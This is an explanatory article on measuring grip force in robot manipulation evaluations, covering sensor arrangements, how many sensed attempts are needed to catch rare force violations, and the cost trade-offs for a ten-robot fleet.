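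Robots are harder to compare when force sensing is optional. "Success" could mean that the task looked complete and the force stayed within its limit on a robot with a sensor, but only that the task looked complete on a robot without one. If both robots used too much force in 10% of their attempts, the one with the sensor would appear to fail more often. The judge should therefore record whether it checked force, and an engineer should compare robots only on checks that all of them received.

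### Cheaper arrangements

An engineer can save money by measuring less, or by measuring only some of the time:

| Arrangement | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Joint torque alone | The gripper's squeeze, and accuracy at low forces |
| An object with built-in sensors | Forces on the objects the robot normally handles |
| Sensors on a few robots | A force check on each attempt by the others |
| Sensors during evaluation only | Force in rewards and data filters, and warnings of later changes |
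| A video-based estimator trained on force labels | Any difference in force that leaves no visible trace |

An object with built-in sensors makes robots easier to compare, because the same sensors measure every gripper's contact forces. Two CoinFTs inside a cup would cost about $22 in materials, while two of the miniature commercial sensors would cost at least $2,400. The cup with sensors has to match the real cup in weight, stiffness and surface, or the policy may grip it differently. Measurements from the cup would also provide little evidence about how the robot handles a peach.

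Sensors installed only for an evaluation can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues attribute ShapeForce's better result on the toy desk to its softness, which let the parts slide into alignment where a rigid wrist produced large forces. A team that evaluated its robots with the soft wrist and then removed it could underestimate how hard they push in normal use. A rigid sensor would avoid most of this problem.

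Training a video-based estimator spreads the cost of a few sensors over many robots. Cortex 2.0 uses outcomes in a similar way. One of its modules learned from warehouse records to score planned movements lower when it associates them with compression, scraping or impacts on edges. The module works on a visual representation of the scene, so it is better suited to predicting a visible collision than to telling a light squeeze from a heavy one.

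### How many attempts need a sensor

To find out whether a policy sometimes uses too much force, an engineer doesn't have to measure every attempt. Suppose violations occur in a fraction p of attempts. The chance that n measured attempts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Share of attempts with a violation | Measured attempts needed |
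|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For rare violations, n is about 3 ÷ p. If 299 attempts contain no violation, the engineer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Observing a violation narrows down the rate much less, since one violation in 59 attempts is compatible with any rate from about 0.04% to 9%.

The formula assumes that the sensor is reliable. If it misses one violation in five, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the engineer needs 373 attempts rather than 299. If the sensor wrongly reports a violation in 1% of gentle attempts, 299 gentle attempts will produce about three false alarms, and someone has to examine each one before counting it against the policy.

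Attempts also have to be independent, and 299 lifts of the same cup on the same afternoon may not be. Faults can be concentrated in a few robots. Suppose one robot in a fleet of ten has a badly adjusted gripper and uses too much force in 10% of its attempts, while the others never do. The rate for the whole fleet is 1%. If the engineer puts sensors on two robots at random, there is an 80% chance that neither is the faulty one, and no number of attempts would then reveal the problem. If the engineer instead moves the sensors around to measure 30 attempts on each of the ten robots, the chance of catching the fault is about 96%.

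The policy has to behave the same on robots with and without sensors. A gel pad may have more friction than the usual fingertip, and a wrist sensor changes the gripper's reach. The safest approach is to give all the robots the same pads and adapters, with working sensors in only a few.

### A fleet of ten robots

Suppose a company runs ten xArm 6 robots with the same policy, and each makes 100 attempts per day. A wrist sensor at $2,970 and two optical fingertips at $499 each add up to $3,968 per robot, before gels, spares and working time. If the conditions above hold, the company can choose between these options:

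| Robots with sensors | Price of sensors | Time for 299 attempts | Time for 2,995 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,968 | 3 days | 30 days |
| 2 | $7,936 | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| 10 | $39,680 | Less than a day | 3 days |

If violations occur in 1% of attempts, equipping all ten robots instead of two saves about a day but costs almost $32,000 more. That is hard to justify for an occasional evaluation. It is easier to justify if the company is looking for violations that occur in 0.1% of attempts, or if the policy changes every week.

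Measuring a sample of attempts is enough to estimate how often a policy is rough, or to rank two policies if their rates differ clearly, but not to filter data. If 5% of the fleet's 1,000 daily attempts are rough, two robots with sensors, making 200 of those attempts, would catch about ten of the 50 rough ones. The company would know roughly how many rough attempts remained in its training data, but not which ones they were. It could train only on the 200 measured attempts, but would then discard 80% of its data. A force penalty in a reward also needs a measurement from every attempt it is meant to influence.

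### When the expense is justified

Whether sensors on every robot pay for themselves depends mainly on what the robot handles. Suppose one robot's sensors last a year, take 30 hours to install at $100 an hour, and prevent damage to one object in 100. If the robot handles 100 objects a day for 250 working days, the sensors save 250 objects for $6,968, or about $28 each. They would pay for themselves if the objects were $50 circuit boards, but not if they were $1 plastic cups.

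Equipping two robots, with the same 30 hours of work, costs $10,936. If the company uses the measurements to correct the policy on all ten robots, and this also saves one object in 100, it prevents damage to 2,500 objects at about $4.40 each. Sampling can therefore be worthwhile when objects are too cheap to justify a sensor on every robot.

The expense of force and touch sensing is hard to justify for rigid, cheap and robust objects, such as steel bolts and wooden blocks, as long as the camera shows the outcome and nobody works within the robot's reach. Even when the camera doesn't show the outcome, there may be a cheaper test than force sensing. For example, after the robot plugs in a USB device, the engineer can check whether the computer detects it. This would confirm the connection, but not that the housing is intact.

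The expense is easier to justify for fragile or valuable objects, parts that may crack inside, and tight insertions that no simple test can check afterwards. When a robot touches people or living tissue, the object's price is irrelevant, and force should be measured in every attempt. Cheap fruit is an intermediate case. If peaches cost 50 cents each, cutting open 299 of them the next day costs about $150 plus labour. This is far less than equipping even one robot with force or touch sensors, and it reveals the bruises directly.
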